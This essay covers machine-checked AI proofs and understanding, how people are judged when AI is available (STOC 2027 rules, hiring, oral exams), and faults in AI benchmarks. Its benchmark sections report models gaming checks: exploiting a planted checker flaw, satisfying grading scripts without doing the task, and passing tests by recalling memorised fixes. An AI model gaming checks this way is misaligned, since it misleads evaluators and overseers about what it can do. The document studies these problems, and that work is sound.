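The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts, he says he does not *know* that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who accepts nothing unless compelled to. Lean automates the sceptic's part, but Friedman thinks its check is a poor substitute for a person's own doubts.

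Those doubts can teach a person something. Friedman repeats an example from David Bessis, who asks the reader to picture a straight line that crosses a circle at three points. Failing to picture this convinces the reader that it is impossible and gives them a sense of why. A message that Lean has accepted the theorem doesn't convince the reader or give them that sense.

By Friedman's demanding standard, most mathematicians do not know most of the theorems they use. "Authority" also covers different situations. Someone who reads a company's announcement relies on the company, while someone who runs the proof through a kernel still relies on software, but not on the author's reputation. Anyone can inspect that software because, as Hales recounts, de Moura persuaded Microsoft to make Lean open-source.

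In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026) considers the objection that mathematicians accept unchecked results every day. He compares an ordinary unread proof to a promissory note, because anyone with the right training can ask to see the argument and follow it. If no human can understand a proof, nobody can redeem the note, and accepting the theorem becomes an act of faith. He calls such theorems "revealed", after religious truths that people accepted from a clergy.

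By this test, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is still a promissory note. Gamburd wrote soon after its release that no one was publicly known to have read all 166 pages, though he thinks that people presumably can. Bastounis and colleagues have since compared parts of the proof with the Lean version. There is also no sharp line between an unread proof and an unreadable one. Very few people could work through all 15,000 pages of the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and mathematicians relied on it for years before a machine had checked it. Gamburd's prediction that AI systems will produce unreadable proofs is better supported, because training rewards a model when the checker accepts its proof, whether or not anyone can follow it.

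### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

This complaint is about explanation rather than truth, so even a perfect checker would not answer it. For example, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². One can prove this by induction, checking that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, turns *n*² into (*n* + 1)². A drawing explains the result better because it shows each odd number as an L-shaped border that turns a square of dots into the next larger square. The proof and the drawing justify the same belief, but the drawing also suggests what else might be true.

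DeMillo and Lipton write that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. Klowden and Tao worry about "odorless" proofs, which look well written and pass every formal test but give less insight than a reader would expect. People usually include hints in their proofs about why the method works and where else it might apply. Training a model only to produce correct proofs does not reward it for including such hints.

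There is some evidence that AI-written proofs are structured differently from those in Mathlib. A proof is shorter if it establishes a useful fact once, as a lemma, and then cites it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared formal proofs with expanded versions that use no lemmas. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the possible compression, compared with 73% for Mathlib. For proofs that did not call on Lean's automation, the figures were 55% and 86%. Other mathematicians often take reusable lemmas from a proof, so these results give the complaint some support. But a compact proof can also be hard to understand, so compression is only a rough measure of insight.

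A result can be hard to understand even when a person can check it without software, so machine checking is not the cause of the difficulty. In July 2026 an AI model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that a brief calculation verifies the counterexample. A person can therefore know that the conjecture is false without trusting any software. Yet Tao said the construction looked like a "massive miracle" and wrote a separate explanation of it. The paper also reports his observation that AI-generated results lead to fewer seminars and collaborations, partly because the people who obtained them cannot answer questions about them.

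People can sometimes come to understand a machine's proof after it is produced. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kallel and El Louadi recount that five mathematicians published a shorter, human-checked version the same day and traced its main ideas to earlier work. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that formalising a proof by hand can also produce understanding. The person who does the work gains that understanding, so the benefit is largely lost when an AI agent does it instead.

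*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable, since a wrong proof may contain a good idea and a correct one may teach nobody anything. But for some purposes, correctness is what people need. An engineer who relies on a theorem may not care why it is true, and Hales values mathematics above all for its reliability in support of science. The paper also suggests that an AI system could rewrite a formal proof in the style of a working mathematician, which might help readers understand it. The kernel would have checked only the formal version, so someone would still have to check the explanation.

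## Judging people by work that others can check

When teachers, conference committees and employers use work to judge a person, they need to know more than whether an answer is correct. People can reach correct answers by luck, by a faulty method or with help, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence about the person who gave it than about the question.

### Guesses

On a test of 40 questions with four options each, someone who guesses blindly gets ten right on average. About one in 18 blind guessers gets 15 or more right.

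The usual correction for guessing on a multiple-choice test divides the number of wrong answers by one less than the number of options per question, then subtracts the result from the number of right answers. Suppose a test has 40 questions with four options each, and a student knows 20 answers and guesses the rest. On average, five guesses are right and 15 are wrong, for a raw score of 25. The corrected score is 25 − 15/3 = 20, the number of answers the student knew.

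This correction works only if students either know an answer or guess blindly. A student who can rule out two options on each of the other 20 questions will get about ten of them right, for a corrected score of 30 − 10/3, or 26.7. A student who believes a wrong answer on all 20 loses marks for guessing without having guessed, and gets 20 − 20/3, or 13.3.

Deducting marks for wrong answers to correct for guessing lowers scores but doesn't change the ranking unless some people leave blanks. With the correction, a blind guess gains nothing on average but an informed guess still gains marks, so a cautious student who leaves blanks tends to score lower than a bolder one who knows no more.

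### Marks for method

A student can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 in both numbers. The method is wrong even though the answer is right. Crossing out the shared digit also works for 19/95, but it turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. An examiner who sees only answers has to choose questions where the likely wrong methods fail, while one who sees the working can spot the mistake on 16/64.

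A student's written working also helps to explain wrong answers. Some children subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so they write 52 − 27 = 35. They get 58 − 23 right but answer 44 for 64 − 28. Another child may borrow correctly but make a slip and write 52 − 27 = 24. Both answers are wrong, but only the children who make the first mistake need to learn how to subtract. Examiners therefore often give marks for a correct method even if the answer is wrong. If a student miscalculates a circle's radius as 4 instead of 5 and then correctly uses that radius to get an area of 16π, many mark schemes deduct marks only for the radius.

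The examiner still has to assume that the steps are the student's own, because someone who copied or memorised a method can write it out perfectly.

### Forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, and a vague one such as "the company may well struggle" is hard to check later because it fits almost any outcome. To make errors visible later, the forecaster has to record a precise event, a deadline and a probability.

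The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts in 1950. In its common form for yes-or-no events, the *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance that a bill will pass by June, a 70% chance that a product will launch and a 20% chance of a strike. The bill passes, but the product doesn't launch and there is no strike. The scores are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.2² = 0.04, and their average is 0.18. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

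When the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the analyst thinks the launch has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.30, which is worse. Without the squaring, the honest forecast would score 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so the rule would reward overconfidence.

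The score for one forecast shows little about a forecaster's skill, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Scores on different questions are also hard to compare. Where it rains one day in 100, someone who forecasts a 1% chance of rain every day scores about 0.01 without any skill. A fair comparison needs many forecasts by different people on the same questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made such a comparison over about two decades, with 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that simple rules such as extrapolating recent trends often did as well as the experts or better.

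### When polish and proofs become cheap

Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, observe that a well-written paper with a strong theoretical result used to be reliable, though indirect, evidence that its authors understood their field. A person can now submit a correct proof, with Lean code, that they could not explain. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, reports that GPT-5.6 proved a well-known conjecture about queues in a single attempt. Turner (2026), in *What Counts as Impact?*, describes a similar problem in biology, where a plausible paper no longer shows that anyone did the research.

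Readers also used style as a signal of quality. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, models a reader who cares about quality but sees only the sum of quality and polish. Judging by this sum used to work well because better work also tended to be better presented. Suppose a good paper has 10 points of quality and 8 of polish, and a weak one has 5 and 3, so the totals are 18 and 8. If AI raises the weak paper's polish to 8, its total rises to 13 and the gap halves. A reader whose impression of each total can be off by up to 4 points either way could always tell which paper was better before, but now might rank the weak one higher.

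Cunningham's brief model leaves out the reader's error, which matters here. If a reader could see the totals exactly, equal polish would help, because any difference between the totals would have to be a difference in quality.

Cunningham expects readers who lose this signal to rely more on an author's reputation, which hurts newcomers most. But AI can also make quality easier to check, which has the opposite effect. A Lean proof, for example, is worth as much from an unknown author as from a famous one. This mostly helps people who want to use the result, since the proof does not show whether its author understands it.

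### The STOC 2027 rules

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science. Its 99-member programme committee voted for new rules for the 2027 meeting and set out its reasons in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- Each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.
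- Authors and reviewers may both use language models, and the committee expects them to disclose how.

The STOC committee wanted to limit the number of papers, discourage mediocre ones and avoid talks by people who cannot answer basic questions about their own work. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just risen by 50% and 66%, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for STOC. In early November 2026, STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions.

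There might have been even more papers without the limit, so that total doesn't show that the limit failed. But a limit per author cannot control the total when many new authors arrive. It can also penalise students, because a supervisor already named on five papers cannot be named on a student's paper, however much they contributed, unless the committee grants an exception.

The videos are meant to be 20 to 30 minutes long. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear on screen and give the talk, but allow AI to help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, yet they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This fits badly with the committee's assurance that the paper is still the main thing under review. A fluent author could have an advantage over a better mathematician who speaks poorly, and an author who doesn't understand the proof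 could rehearse a script. Viewers can't ask the speaker questions, although unanswered questions were one of the committee's main worries.

Videos also take time to watch and make. If each of 1,665 videos ran 25 minutes and had one viewer on the committee, watching them all would take about 694 hours, or seven hours per member. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, enjoys making such videos and spends half a week on each (Huiberts, 2026, *The STOC Video*). The committee asks only for a plain recording, which would take less time.

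STOC submissions now name their authors, whereas under its earlier double-blind reviewing, authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. The committee thinks that authors should stand behind their work, and names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. *Fairness Trade-offs in Expert Evaluation* (Borowiecki and Law, 2026) explains that hiding identities limits bias but may also hide information about quality. At STOC, the video makes anonymity impossible anyway. Reviewers who are unsure about a proof may therefore rely on the author's reputation, as Cunningham predicts.

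The committee describes the rules as experiments. FOCS, the other leading conference, is surveying researchers about possible changes of its own until 4 January 2027 (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026, *FOCS community survey*).

### Three papers and a chalk talk

Hiring committees have the same problem, with more at stake for each person. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a proposal by a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider any number of works from before July 2026, but at most three later ones, chosen by the candidate. They would also test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly, for example with more mathematical interviews or a "chalk talk" at a blackboard.

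In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts reports that German and Dutch research funders already judge applicants on only a few papers, as did every hiring committee on which Huiberts has served. If only three papers count, a new one helps only if it is better than the applicant's third best, which removes most of the reward for rushing out minor results. However, only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for used this format, so a young researcher can't rely on being judged this way.

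Limiting candidates to three papers has weaknesses. A candidate who generates 30 papers with AI and submits the best three still gains from having more to choose from. Candidates with long records from before July 2026 can submit all of that work, while someone who started a doctorate in 2025 may have almost none. The three papers are also useful only if somebody reads them. As a department chair, Fortnow asked candidates for one paper and was not sure it always got read.

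Other evidence about who did the work is getting weaker. Fortnow expects candidates to word their AI disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees judge them by those disclosures. Many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, recommends that committees count more kinds of work, such as clear exposition and formalisation, and consider explanatory videos. It acknowledges that these changes may burden faculty for a time.

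Pal and Park use game theory to work out when testing understanding would change how people study. In their model, applicants choose between deep study and shallow study with AI. Strong applicants produce many papers either way, but middling ones do so only with AI. The department sees how many papers each applicant has and whether they pass a test of understanding. Those who understand always pass, and the others sometimes pass by luck.

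Suppose 100 strong applicants study deeply, 300 middling ones use AI, and the test catches 80% of those who lack understanding. Then 60 of the 300 pass, so only 100 of the 160 applicants who have many papers and pass the test understand their field. If the test caught 95%, 100 of 115 would.

Deep study must also be worth the effort. An applicant who relies on AI has a 20% chance of passing, so deep study raises the chance of getting a job by 80 percentage points. It is worthwhile only if the applicant values avoiding the extra effort at no more than 80% of the value of the job.

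If a department values a long list of papers enough to hire on that alone, the test makes no difference, and in the model everyone who has a choice chooses AI. If the department doesn't hire on the list alone, several outcomes can be stable. In the worst, nobody studies deeply, and the department hires nobody because it assumes that every pass is luck. In a better one, the department hires anyone who passes, even with few papers, and both strong and middling applicants study deeply. A chalk talk is therefore unlikely to change how people study unless departments also stop rewarding volume.

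### Oral examination

*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that hiring and graduate education in mathematics rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination. Outside mathematics, *Let's Bring Back the Quodlibet* (Leef, 2026) proposes that universities examine academic candidates orally, in the style of medieval debates in which a scholar took questions on any subject.

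An examiner can ask follow-up questions, which is impossible with a paper or a video. For example, the examiner can remove one assumption from a theorem and ask which step of the proof fails. A candidate who has only memorised the proof may be unable to answer. But passing the examination doesn't show who found the proof. Harlev used AI to solve an open problem about queues, then spent three weeks with an adviser looking for the idea that made the argument clear. Someone who does that could pass a demanding examination on a model's proof, and a department that wants people who understand mathematics might be glad to hire them.

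Examiners often disagree. The US National Board of Medical Examiners dropped its bedside oral examination in the 1960s, after a study of about 10,000 candidates found a correlation below 0.25 between two examiners' independent marks. At 0.25, averaging the marks of nine examiners would give a reliability of 9 × 0.25/(1 + 8 × 0.25), or 0.75, where 1 would mean that the choice of examiners made no difference. Examiners can agree more closely if they ask every candidate the same questions and decide beforehand what counts as a good answer, but this leaves less room for the follow-up questions that make oral examinations useful.

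Examiners' time limits how many people a department can examine. Giving each of 200 applicants an hour with three examiners would take 600 hours. Examining a shortlist of six would take only 18 hours, but the committee would have to draw up the shortlist from papers and letters, which it no longer trusts. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could test how well candidates understand their research, though he suspects that departments would feel uneasy about it.

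An oral examination can also fail people who do understand, a possibility that Pal and Park's model excludes. Nervous candidates, those who stammer and those working in a second language are at obvious risk. The evidence is mixed. In an experiment reported in 2012, Mark Huxham and colleagues randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions orally or in writing. The oral group got higher marks, and the researchers found no sign that oral exams disadvantaged particular groups, though students tended to be more nervous about them. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a disadvantage for a small group.

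Results from a British examination for family doctors, which tests candidates in simulated consultations, are more worrying. The examination is not purely oral, but examiners still judge a live performance. Aneez Esmail and Chris Roberts found in 2013 that the odds of failing at the first attempt were about three and a half times as high for British-trained candidates from ethnic minorities as for their white colleagues, even after allowing for scores on a machine-marked test of knowledge. They could not tell from the data whether the cause was biased marking or a difference in the skills that only the consultations tested. Examiners cannot mark a live performance anonymously, as they can a written paper.

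## Judging language models by tasks with checkable answers

A language model can answer thousands of questions, far more than a hiring committee can put to each candidate, and anyone with access to the model can ask them again. Researchers call a fixed set of such tasks a *benchmark*. To make the marking repeatable, they choose the tasks, write an answer key or program tests, extract the final answer from the model's text, check it against the key or tests, and publish enough for others to do the same. Errors at any of these steps can affect the score.

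### Choosing the tasks

Models learn from text on the web, so a published benchmark may end up in their training data. A model can then score well by recalling answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty marking, describes a test for this on the competition problems in MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A high MATH-500 score from the Qwen model is therefore poor evidence that it can solve new problems.

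Some authors keep their tasks secret to prevent this. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a benchmark of 338 very hard mathematics problems, only 12 of which are public. But outsiders then cannot look for errors in the rest.

Choosing tasks because models fail them can also raise the share of tasks with wrong answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam screened out questions that the models of the time got right. A question with a wrong key easily passes this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have wrong keys, and models answer 90% of the others correctly. The filter keeps 95 sound questions and, unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the key, all 50 faulty ones. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% of those proposed to about a third of the finished test.

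### Wrong answers in the key

In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for research, compared biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam with the scientific literature and found that about 29% were wrong or misleading. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The exam's makers checked similar questions themselves and estimated the rate at 18%, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's.

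In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts decided whether to keep it. The researchers kept 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the other 689, sometimes because experts disagreed. Corrections could also concern ambiguous questions or badly formatted answers, so the 73% of questions that did not pass unchanged did not necessarily all have wrong answers.

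Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revision. On questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. Part of the gain may come from the revision method, because models suggested some of the repairs, although experts made the final decisions.

The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released a refined version called HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The same firm's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable because the questions differ.

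FrontierMath had similar trouble, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so few people have time to check the answer key. A strong model reduces this work, because people can start with the problems where its answer differs from the key.

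### What a 96% score can mean

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one right answer, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95%. A model that scores 96% must have given at least ten of the key's wrong answers. It may have made the same mistakes as the key's author, or it may have seen the key in training.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, its answer key is wrong on 50 of them, and a model scores 96%. The model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 91% to 99%. At best, it gave the key's wrong answer to 10 of those 50 questions and answered the other 990 correctly. At worst, it gave the key's wrong answer to all 50 and answered 910 of the other 950 correctly. A model that scores 95% may be better than one that scores 96%. Rerunning the test won't show which is better, so someone has to find the faulty questions.

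### Marking programs that reject right answers

Even with a perfect answer key, a marking program has to find the model's final answer and decide whether it matches. If the key has 1/2, the program should also accept 0.5. Gupta and Joshi report that the answer extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a large set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. FrontierMath avoids some of these difficulties by asking for a short Python function that returns the answer, so the marking program receives a mathematical object instead of a sentence.

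Programs that mark mathematics answers by fixed rules rarely accept wrong ones, but they often reject right ones. In results that Gupta and Joshi summarise, at least 99% of the mathematics answers these programs accepted were right, but the programs accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted just 35% to 58% of the right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that these false rejections become more common as models get stronger.

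In one audit of about 226,000 answers rejected by marking software, 38.5% were correct. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most wrongful rejections to differences in language, format and notation. The software's settings also affect how many correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe four configurations of widely used marking software that accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

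Errors by the grading program can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly, but the program rejects 10% of those correct answers because of how the model writes fractions. Model B answers 85% correctly, and the program rejects only 2% of its correct answers. A scores 81% and B scores 83.3%.

A language model can mark the answers instead of a rule-based program, as in Artificial Analysis's tests with HLE-Diamond, and may recognise answers in an unexpected form. But model markers tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, one model marker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while one rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

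At the model marker's rates, a model that is right 80% of the time would score 0.8 × 0.838 + 0.2 × 0.336, or about 73.8%. One that is right 50% of the time would score 58.7%, so the 30-point difference between them shrinks to 15 points. In general, marking errors multiply the difference between two models by 1 − *a* − *r*, where *a* is the rate of false acceptance and *r* the rate of false rejection. Here the multiplier is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or 0.502. Anyone who knows both rates can calculate a model's true accuracy from its score, but only if the rates are the same for every model. They were not the same in the example with fractions.

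### Coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks use program tests instead of an answer key, and any finite set of tests can miss errors. HumanEval, an early benchmark of short Python functions, came with few tests per problem. When researchers increased the number of tests about 80-fold, models' success rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, and 11% of the benchmark's own solutions turned out to be wrong.

Stricter tests can reject correct programs. On another benchmark, MBPP, 15.3% of one model's programs passed the original tests but failed a larger set. When researchers inspected programs of this kind, only about half were wrong.

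SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and has to fix the bug. The benchmark then runs tests on the changed code. Some of them fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that the change has not broken anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

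OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and 59.4% had serious faults:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too strict. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
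- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for. One description covers a single bug, but the tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% figure comes only from tasks that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. A model that failed all 82 could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

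But some models pass faulty tasks because they have seen the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced the feature the tests required. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for at least some tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents and researchers then found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Both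 reviews examined only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed faults in any other task.

Models evidently pass many of the broken tasks, since the top score would otherwise be about 70%. One reason is that some tests are too weak. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers named most often, whereas the agents named it for only 4.1% in their review. Gupta and Joshi cite a search for wrong fixes that would still pass on SWE-bench Verified, which found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

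A newer benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, also assesses whether a maintainer would accept a change into the software project, according to Artificial Analysis. In addition to the tests, a language model judges each change against a list of criteria. A change that fails any essential check scores zero.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A model can reach a right answer by a wrong method, like a student who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. A grader who checks only the final answer would give the model full credit.

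In early 2025, language models did well in math competitions that ask only for a number. But when Ivo Petrov and colleagues had experts mark the models' full proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, nearly every model earned less than 5% of the marks. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about a quarter.

These results are now out of date. By July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with full written proofs. In 2026, models produced Lean proofs of previously unproved results, and experts who read OpenAI's ten August results did not confirm a serious error in any main theorem. Strong models can reason correctly about hard mathematics, but a final-answer score does not show whether they did so on a particular question. To establish that, someone has to mark the argument or have Lean check it.

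### Publishing enough for a re-run

Repeating a score requires the same tasks, model version, instructions, tools, limits, number of attempts, and grader with the same settings, because changing any of these can change the result. For example, Surge AI and Artificial Analysis run GDP.pdf, Surge's benchmark of questions about long documents, in different ways. Surge gives models the original files and grades answers with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis gives them extracted text and page images, grades answers with GPT-5.6 Luna, and warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

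Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also publish the marker's verdicts and its error rates on the tested model's answers, because those error rates can differ between models.

Readers also need to know how many questions a test has. If a model scores 68% on 1,000 questions, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 3 points either way. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, has 66 tasks, so at a score of 50% the margin is about 12 points. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the effect of luck in single attempts but not the effect of having only 66 tasks.

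An average can also hide how often a model fails on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, grouped into families of four related ones. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family. Much of this drop is expected, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 88.5% of the time.

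### Verifier's law

Benchmarks with automatic marking can also serve as training material. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei gives five conditions that make training easier:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
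4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions as better or worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

In one common method of training a model on a checker's verdicts, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the checker marks each 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the marks vary. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing answer gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The program then adjusts the model to make answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the question contributes nothing to training.

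Fast checks that can run in parallel allow many of these adjustments. Wei points out that people can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests. Some tasks are hard to make easier to check. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that models have solved most of these benchmarks. But as Wei also says, a benchmark that failed those conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so popular benchmarks provide little evidence about how fast AI improves at work that is hard to check. Wei's other example, Google's AlphaEvolve, fits the law well. It proposes and tests many solutions to a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons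 of a given size.

The fourth condition needs refining, because some checker errors do far more damage than others. If errors are random, a simple model predicts that learning slows by the same factor as before, 1 − *a* − *r*. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of the training questions. The language model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when every verdict was correct.

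Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. Egashira and colleagues planted a flaw in a checker so that it accepted any answer with a certain feature. A model trained with this checker learned to produce that feature, and its true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound checker. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

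Models sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task even when nobody has planted a flaw. In tests on tasks marked by a script, 13 leading models did this at rates ranging from 0% to 22.3% by model. Improving the scripts cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed just as many tasks as before. Scores from a script without such improvements may therefore overstate a model's ability.

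### When people judge the work

If models improve fastest at tasks a program can mark, and programs also mark most benchmarks, measured progress may be faster than progress on other work. Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge", with much greater ability at checkable tasks. In a small example from Gupta and Joshi, a model trained to satisfy written marking criteria scored better on them. But judges who compared its answers with the original model's without using the criteria preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts.

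The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects, which are harder to grade. People judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

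So models have also improved at work that a program can't mark. Fable 5.2 still scored much higher on Humanity's Last Exam than on the freelance projects. It got 74.2% on the exam with tools, while the best score was 8% when the exam came out in January 2025. But we can't tell from these two scores how much checkability matters, because the exam and the freelance projects also differ in difficulty and in the skills they require. A better test would compare tasks that differ only in how easily a program can check them.

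Human judging avoids some faults of automatic marking, since a person can accept a good solution that the test's author did not foresee. But it is slower and more expensive, and a second group of judges may disagree with the first, so scores on the Remote Labor Index are harder for others to reproduce.
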